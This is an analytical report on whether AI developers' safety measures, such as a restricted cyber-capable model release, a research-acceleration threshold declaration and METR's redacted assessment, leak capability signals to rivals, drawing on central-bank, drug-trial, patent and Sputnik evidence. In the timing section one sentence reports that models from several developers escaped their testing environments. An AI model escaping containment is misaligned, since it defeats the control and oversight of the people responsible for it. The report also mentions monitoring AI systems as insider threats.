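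The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested how well models could turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, ahead of 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. With such scores available, rivals could learn little more about the model's strength in cybersecurity from the restriction.

Rivals could still learn something about the model's history and Anthropic's plans. Launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so Anthropic had the model at least several weeks before it told the public. A rival might also have wondered whether Anthropic was withholding the model because it was dangerous or because it was too expensive to run for millions of customers. Each explanation implies a different release date for a similar product.

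The defensive work was visible in public data before the announcement. In March, the firms with access disclosed nearly twice as many software flaws as in an average month of 2025, and by June more than four times as many. A rival following vulnerability databases could have noticed an unusual rise across a dozen large companies and suspected a new tool. That would have been a leak in the strict sense, since nobody had yet announced anything. However, the pattern is much easier to recognise in hindsight.

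Competitors also began with unequal information. Google develops frontier models and was a launch partner, so some of its staff could see how Mythos Preview performed in March. OpenAI was not a named partner, and Chinese companies could not get the model because Anthropic bars firms controlled from China. The announcement should therefore have changed beliefs less at Google than at OpenAI or Chinese developers.

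In an interview that Ding cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing." On this view, the restriction was evidence of Anthropic's wish for attention, not of unusual danger or strength. But Altman was talking about a competitor's product, and an executive's public statements may differ from what the company believes.

Mosk's results suggest that the programme did more than attract attention. He compared firms that had access with technology firms in China and Russia, which did not. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the others. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, though the number of exploited flaws did not change. Anthropic chose the participants, and the data show when companies issued fixes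 but not when users installed them. Even so, a purely promotional programme would probably not produce this pattern, and improving security gives Anthropic a reason to invest that is unrelated to impressing rivals.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at a baseline rate. For the doubling to count, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must look likely. Anthropic may have already observed the doubling or only expect it.

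Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic changed its account over about two weeks, partly by amending its securities filing. The table adds METR's assessment, which appeared in the middle of the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
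| 5 November | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but calls the judgement uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic announced the determination directly and its policy defined what it meant, but rivals had to infer the evidence behind it. The statements of 9 and 10 November together imply that Anthropic expected models beyond Mythos 5.2 to sustain or increase its pace. Anthropic did not name those models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date.

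METR had already published its estimate of a doubling, so a rival that trusted METR had less to learn five days later. The new information was that Anthropic's management expected the faster pace to continue. A developer's forecast is valuable evidence because it draws on internal results that rivals can't see. But a developer that applies its policy cautiously might declare a threshold met on a forecast that another would consider too weak.

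Deterrence is an unlikely motive, given where Anthropic published the disclosure. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American companies must describe important risks to investors before they sell shares, so the timing depended partly on the share sale. The disclosure was therefore closer to compulsory reporting than to a voluntary warning, although Anthropic still decided when to make the determination.

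Investors may also have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, as the core business plan in the filing, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A statement that research was accelerating could therefore be both a warning to regulators and a promising sign to shareholders. Rivals had reason to consider its appeal to investors when judging how much it revealed.

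The policy also calls for safety work that rivals may be able to see. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. A large increase in such work could have revealed the acceleration if Anthropic had not announced the threshold first, but after the announcement rivals would largely expect the increase.

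### What Anthropic kept from METR's readers

METR's study of Anthropic provides the strongest testimony that a developer fears helping its rivals through safety work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

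Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic allowed METR to publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them.

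Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, defended the redactions. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish's explanation suggests a fear that rivals would copy Anthropic's methods. A competitor that learned a better way to train models could go faster even if its view of Anthropic's lead did not change. The leak, by contrast, concerns only what rivals believe about a developer's strength.

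According to Zinner, METR's list of withheld material includes "forecasts of metrics for future models". These are more relevant to the leak because a rival can learn from them how strong the developer expects to be, even if they don't explain how to build a model. Anthropic's decision to withhold the forecasts suggests that it worried about revealing its strength as well as its techniques. It could also have had an ordinary commercial reason, especially in the weeks before a share sale.

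Anthropic let METR report a doubling, so it evidently did not consider every sign of strength too dangerous to share. The redactions show that Anthropic expected some details to help its competitors, but they are not evidence that any competitor would have sped up after learning from the safety assessment that Anthropic was ahead.

### How well rivals know one another

Public rankings give competitors a common starting point for judging each other's strength. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But such rankings omit unreleased models, which can change the order considerably.

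Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's data on internal models refute an argument an observer could make from Anthropic's public models alone, that Mythos had been a single large jump and progress had not otherwise sped up. Including these data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. The estimate uses a version of an index that combines many tests. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the estimate remained quite uncertain even with good access.

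The doubt matters because small differences in speed add up. In six months, Anthropic would make 7.8 months' worth of its former progress at 1.3 times the old pace, 12 months' worth at twice the pace, and 18 months' worth at three times. If a rival knew exactly how strong Anthropic was today but could narrow its speed only to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, then after six months it would be uncertain about roughly ten months of progress at the old pace. That could easily exceed the lead itself, given how close together Amodei believes the leading companies are.

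METR's findings surprised well-informed outsiders. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, although Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before the assessment. Rivals probably knew more than Greenblatt, because they could see how much AI was speeding up their own research. But a company that assumes its competitors are like itself will misjudge any competitor that has found a better method.

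Companies also learn about one another through private channels. The clearest example concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to Ding, OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough. Rumours are imprecise, but they can reach a company long before a publication does.

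Outside evaluators may make developers' estimates of their relative positions more alike. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial assessments of frontier risks. If it published comparable measurements for several developers, each would have a better idea of its position, but an error in METR's method could bias all their estimates in the same direction.

Developers seem to know their rivals' released models well and their unreleased models much less well. A safety measure for a released product should therefore reveal little, while one for an internal model could change rivals' beliefs much more if no published results explain it.

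### How rivals responded

OpenAI expanded its "trusted access" programme for cybersecurity shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The programme gives vetted users more access to capabilities that OpenAI restricts for the public. Anthropic's announcement may have prompted the expansion, but the programme had been running since February. It is also unclear whether the expansion was an attempt to catch up with Anthropic. Wider access can win customers from a competitor or help defenders fix their software, as Project Glasswing did, without OpenAI having to train a stronger model sooner.

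The Navier–Stokes episode is better evidence of pursuit, because OpenAI described what prompted the work. It shows that a frontier developer can have enough spare capacity to redirect effort within days, and leaks can speed up rivals only if those rivals have such capacity. But OpenAI was responding to a rumour of mathematical progress, not to a safety measure. It also worked on a single problem, and there is no indication that it brought forward the training of a new model.

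In September 2026, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for developers to pace the frontier, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from competition.

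A chief executive gives up little by endorsing an industry-wide slowdown, and may expect that it will never happen or hope that it will burden smaller competitors more. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would accept on-site evaluators unilaterally but wanted the rest of its proposals to apply across the industry. Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining by six weeks, which was a greater sacrifice than any of the September endorsements. A competitor could show that its support went beyond words only by making a comparable delay or reducing its planned computing power.

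### Why timing alone cannot show the cause

Frontier companies announce new models and programmes so often that one will frequently follow a rival's safety measure by chance. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and each makes a notable announcement once every six weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one does so in any given two-week period is

1 − e^(−3 × 2/6) = 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

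An analyst who looked for a rival's response within two weeks of each safety measure would usually find what appeared to be one, even if rivals had ignored the measures.

Companies can also react to the same developments, so one company's measure might come shortly before another's without causing it. By early 2026, more than one company had models useful for cybersecurity, which would have encouraged each to set up controlled access. Over the summer, models from several developers escaped their testing environments, which may have led executives to support pacing whether or not Amodei had called for it.

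Even if Anthropic's April announcement did change OpenAI's plans, the restriction may not have been the reason. The announcement combined a warning about software flaws, test scores, a new programme and a list of powerful partners. Within days, the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of large banks about the model, and the governor of the Bank of England described it as a serious cyber risk. OpenAI could have responded to any of this, or to the sudden public interest in AI for cyber defence. To isolate the effect of what the restriction revealed, one would need a case in which a developer restricted a model but published no results for it, and rivals had no other source of information.

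The date of a public announcement can also be the wrong point from which to measure a programme's effects. Disclosures of software flaws by the Glasswing firms rose in March, before the April launch, because the firms already had the model. An analyst who dated the programme's effects from April would have mistaken some of them for an earlier trend. Rivals that hear rumours can also respond before an announcement, which makes the announcement look irrelevant.

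Mosk could deal with some of these problems by using firms in China and Russia, which never had access to Mythos Preview, as a comparison group. Studies of AI developers' responses have no such group, since every developer could read the same announcement. A partial substitute would be to compare rivals that already knew a great deal with those that did not. If the news about Mythos Preview mattered, OpenAI should have changed its plans more than Google, which had partner access in March. But the two companies also differ in their products, finances and spare computing power, so comparing them could not settle the question.

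The public record is also more likely to show companies speeding up than holding back. A company that speeds up eventually launches a model and may be proud to describe how quickly its staff reacted, while one that drops a project because a rival seems too far ahead has little reason to tell anyone. Counting announcements would therefore overstate how much safety measures speed up rivals.

Dated internal records would be much stronger evidence. If a company brought a planned training run forward from January to November after a rival's safety announcement, and minutes from a meeting between the announcement and the change gave the announcement as the reason, the case for a causal link would no longer rest only on the order of events. The minutes would also have to show what the company had inferred. "They must have something powerful" would suggest a leak, while "their test scores are better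 than ours" would suggest a reaction to what the rival had published directly.

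## Evidence from central banks, patents and arms races

Researchers can date events more precisely in some fields than in AI. Central banks announce interest rates at a set time, drug companies register their trials, and governments have declassified much of their Cold War intelligence. In each field, people tried to work out what someone else's visible act implied. None of these acts was a safety investment, so how well the evidence applies to AI depends on how closely each case resembles a developer's situation.

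### What an interest-rate decision reveals

When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates unexpectedly, borrowing costs more, so forecasters should expect slower growth. Nakamura and Steinsson (2018), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, found that forecasts of growth rose instead. They explain this by an *information effect*, in which forecasters conclude that the Fed raised rates because it knows the economy is stronger than they had thought. A rate rise would then reveal what the Fed knows about the economy, much as a safety investment does when it reveals a developer's strength.

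Romer and Romer (2000) similarly found that the Fed knew things about future inflation that private forecasters did not, and that outsiders could infer some of this from its rate changes. Bauer and Swanson (2023) dispute both findings in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*.

They first reproduced Nakamura and Steinsson's result with the same 120 announcements from 1995 to 2014. They measured the surprise in each announcement by how much short-term interest rates moved in the surrounding 30 minutes. For each percentage point of surprise tightening, the average growth forecast of a panel of about 50 professionals rose by 0.92 points. But the panel reports only once a month, and the Fed usually makes its announcement around the middle of the month. By then the government has often published new figures on jobs and prices. Strong figures could lead forecasters to expect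 more growth and the Fed to raise rates, without either learning anything from the other.

Bauer and Swanson therefore added the earlier news to the regression. The table, based on 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019, shows how much forecasts changed for each percentage point of surprise tightening.

| Forecast | Earlier news left out | Earlier news included |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.39 | +0.33 |
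| Economic growth | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Inflation | +0.29 | −0.04 |

With the news included, a surprise tightening goes with higher expected unemployment and lower expected growth, as standard theory predicts. Both estimates are statistically significant, while the inflation estimate is close to zero.

They also asked the forecasters directly, and 36 of the 52 firms on the panel replied. After a surprise rise in the Fed's main interest rate, 18 would lower their growth forecast, 13 would leave it alone and 5 said it would depend on other factors. None would routinely raise it. Of the 34 who answered a question about the Fed's own published projections, 24 said they did not revise their growth forecasts in response.

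Share prices showed little sign of an information effect either. If a rate rise signals good news about the economy, share prices should fall less than usual. In the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result, shares fell by 8.0% per point of surprise, compared with 7.1% in the others.

Finally, the Fed had little extra knowledge to reveal. From 1990 to 2013, its internal forecasts of growth and unemployment were about as accurate as the panel's. The Fed forecast inflation better than the panel for the current quarter, but not for the following quarters. Bauer and Swanson attribute the Fed's advantage in Romer and Romer's data, which ended in 1991, to the unusual fall in inflation in the early 1980s.

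The survey may understate how much forecasters learn from the Fed, since people who sell forecasts may overrate their own. Bauer and Swanson also accept that a small information effect could exist but be hidden by the ordinary effect of higher rates. Other economists still use the idea, including Ai and Hu (2025), who built a model around the information effect and found the model's main predictions consistent with how asset markets respond.

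The absence of a large effect at the Fed is weak evidence that AI safety investments don't reveal a developer's strength. The Fed and private forecasters study mostly the same data, whereas a developer has unreleased models that its rivals cannot test. The forecasters also don't compete with the Fed, so their reactions show at most what people infer from a policy, not whether rivals would race in response.

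### Learning about caution instead of strength

If investors had already seen the economic news, it is odd that the Fed's response surprised them. Yet earlier news explained 12% to 20% of the variation in the surprises. Bauer and Swanson's explanation is that investors underestimated how strongly the Fed reacts to the economy. In their model,

interest rate = a × state of the economy + random shock

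surprise = (a − investors' estimate of a) × state of the economy + random shock

Suppose the state of the economy is 2, a is 0.5 and investors think a is 0.4. They expect an interest rate of 0.8 but, even without a random shock, get 1.0. They learn something about the Fed's policy from the surprise of 0.2, but nothing new about the economy, which they could already see.

Rivals could make the same kind of discovery about an AI developer. If a developer had responded to the model escapes of summer 2026 with a longer pause than its rivals expected, it might only have been more cautious than they had thought. In that case, they would have no reason to raise their estimate of its hidden strength, and its next pause would surprise them less.

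AI developers also react to the same news, which makes it hard to measure how much they are pursuing each other. Bauer and Swanson could separate out the influence of shared news because they had 217 announcements and a dated record of the news before each one. AI developers have taken far fewer comparable safety measures, and they rarely publish their training schedules.

### Progress by strong and weak rivals

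Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, studied how drug companies respond when a rival registers the start of a clinical trial. They invested less in research when the rival was strong and more when it was weak. The deterrent effect was stronger in fields where trials often succeed, perhaps because a strong rival that starts a trial there is more likely to win.

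This fits the patent-race models, in which news of a lead can make a follower quit. If AI companies behaved the same way, a safety measure that revealed a leader's strength would slow some rivals down. But a safety budget is less direct evidence of progress than a registered trial. A successful drug can also have years of patent protection, whereas the leading AI companies expect to overtake one another within months.

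Firms choose what to announce, which complicates the comparison. In Shao, Wu and Zhang's *Strategic disclosure in R&D races*, according to Ding, firms disclose a milestone when it discourages rivals more than it encourages them. If so, announced milestones will discourage rivals more often than a random sample of milestones would. A developer that must contain a dangerous model can't wait until the news would discourage rivals, so its safety measures could provoke more pursuit than voluntary announcements do.

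*Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, another study of drug companies, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report the results of its own finished trials.

### What firms do when a rival fails

A rival's failure leaves more of the market for everyone else, but it may also suggest that a shared approach does not work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, compared the two effects using drug projects from 1997 to 2014 that were in phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works.

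The type of failure matters. For example, a firm that must spend another 20 to finish a project has a 40% chance of earning 60. Its expected revenue is 24, so it continues. A competitor then drops out, which raises the prize to 80. If the competitor used a different technology, the firm's expected revenue rises to 32. If it used the same technology and its failure halves the firm's chance of success, expected revenue falls to 16 and the firm should stop.

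Krieger found that the technological lesson was usually stronger.

| Failed competitor's project | Effect on the rate at which firms ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different market, same technology | Rose by 18% |
| Same market, different technology | No effect on average |

When a competitor's project failed in the same market but used a different technology, firms were more likely to continue their own projects, but only if the market had little competition to begin with. Firms with projects in the final stage of trials reacted less to all kinds of news about competitors. Krieger estimates that without these lessons, firms would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters, 3.7% more than they did, and that the lessons redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

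Two similar drugs can also fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger therefore repeated the analysis with projects that were less likely to have failed on their own. The results held up, which makes a common cause less likely.

The leading AI developers sell similar products and build them in similar ways, so they resemble the firms that reacted most strongly to competitors' setbacks in Krieger's results. If one of them revealed a serious technical obstacle, the others would have good reason to reconsider their plans. But a model can be dangerous because it is capable, so a hazard warning also shows rivals what is possible. Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous because it was so good at finding software flaws, and a rival could see that as a reason to build something similar.

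### Waiting for other firms' results

A 2017 rule from the US Food and Drug Administration strengthened the requirement to publish trial results. Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared trials before and after the change in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*. Firms reported 78% of completed phase II trials within two years, up from 68%. Most of the increase came from unsuccessful trials, where the share rose from 60% to 75%.

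Research also slowed after the rule. The median phase II trial took about 900 days, up from about 700. Firms followed fewer than half of phase I trials with another trial within a year, down from nearly 70%. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the delay with a model of two firms that can each run a trial now or wait. A firm that waits may see its rival's result first and avoid a costly failure. If the firms' products don't compete, there is an equilibrium in which each starts immediately with probability

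(1 − δ)v / (δαg)

Here v is the expected profit from a trial, α is the chance that a rival's result becomes public and g is the expected gain from seeing it. The discount factor δ is what a profit of 1 in the next period is worth today.

Suppose a trial costs 20 and has a 30% chance of earning 100, so v is 10. There is an 80% chance that both drugs succeed or fail together. After a rival's failure, the firm's own chance of success falls to 6%, so skipping the trial saves it 14 on average. The rival fails 70% of the time, so g is 9.8. If δ is 0.8, each firm starts immediately 51% of the time when half of all results become public, but only 26% of the time when all do. The model also has equilibria in which one firm starts and the other waits.

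With the same numbers, if waiting one period halves the value of success, both firms start immediately even when every result becomes public. AI developers may be closer to this case, since they can lose their position by waiting a few months. Compulsory publication of safety tests would then be less likely to make them wait for one another than the drug results suggest. If they lost little enough by waiting, the same rule could slow them down, which is the opposite of what happens in Ding's example of compulsory public warnings.

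Costs or technology could also have changed around 2017, so the slowdown alone does not prove that firms were waiting. Better evidence is that after the rule took effect, but not before, firms were less likely to start a new trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results.

Firms responded differently depending on which drugs the news was about. They became more likely to start their own phase II trials when more drugs with the same biological mechanism succeeded in phase II, and less likely when more of them failed. But successes among competing drugs in the same therapeutic class discouraged new trials, and failures encouraged them. A visible AI safety measure could likewise encourage a rival that sees it as proof that something can be built, and discourage one that sees it as proof that someone else has already won the customers.

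### Earlier publication of patents

Before a 1999 law took effect, US patent applications usually stayed secret until the patent office granted a patent. The law required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the idea because they thought it would discourage invention.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimated the law's effects by comparing American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The law brought American publication forward by about a year and a half, while the European office had always published after 18 months. According to their CEPR summary, *Patent publication and innovation*, the American patents gained nearly 15% more citations from later inventors than their European counterparts, and their first citation came 25% sooner.

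Very similar patents also overlapped less than before, which suggests that inventors avoided repeating one another's work. Patents in more distant but related fields overlapped more, as inventors borrowed ideas from further away. Hegde and colleagues found that companies increased their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay they had faced under the old system.

The comparison with European twins makes this good evidence that technical disclosure speeds up research. It is poor evidence about safety spending, because a competitor can use a patent's explanation of how an invention works without changing its opinion of the inventor's strength. The result is more relevant to the technical details that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

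### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The launch was expensive and hard to fake, and it proved that Soviet rockets were powerful. Many Americans went further and concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles generally and would soon have large numbers of them.

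The United States sped up after Sputnik. Within a year it had set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had passed a law to fund more teaching of science and languages. But not everything that followed was a response. The government had announced plans for a satellite in 1955, although it let the Army team that launched the first American satellite go ahead only after Sputnik.

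The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief that his country had many missiles, boasting in 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 in a year. American intelligence estimates of the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, a new National Intelligence Estimate used spy satellite photographs to put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The true figure was about four, and the United States had many more.

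Americans reacted differently depending on what they knew. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, which showed no sign of a large Soviet missile force. He expanded the missile programme but resisted demands for a much bigger one. He could not easily publish the evidence without exposing the flights. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election and enlarged the missile programmes as president, even though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap. Kennedy also wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so the false belief was not the only reason for the build-up.

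Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts were displays of capability, not safety measures. Khrushchev wanted to look strong, whereas a developer that restricts a model may only want to prevent harm. Governments at the height of the Cold War also had more to fear from falling behind than a company does. But a rival could misread a safety measure as many Americans misread Sputnik. A restricted release may show that a developer has one dangerous model, but not that it has a stronger successor in training or enough chips to serve millions of customers. A rival that assumed all three could race to close a gap that did not exist.

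Correcting the mistake did not end the competition. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of American cities. Historians disagree about his motives, but many think he partly wanted a quick way to narrow America's actual lead.
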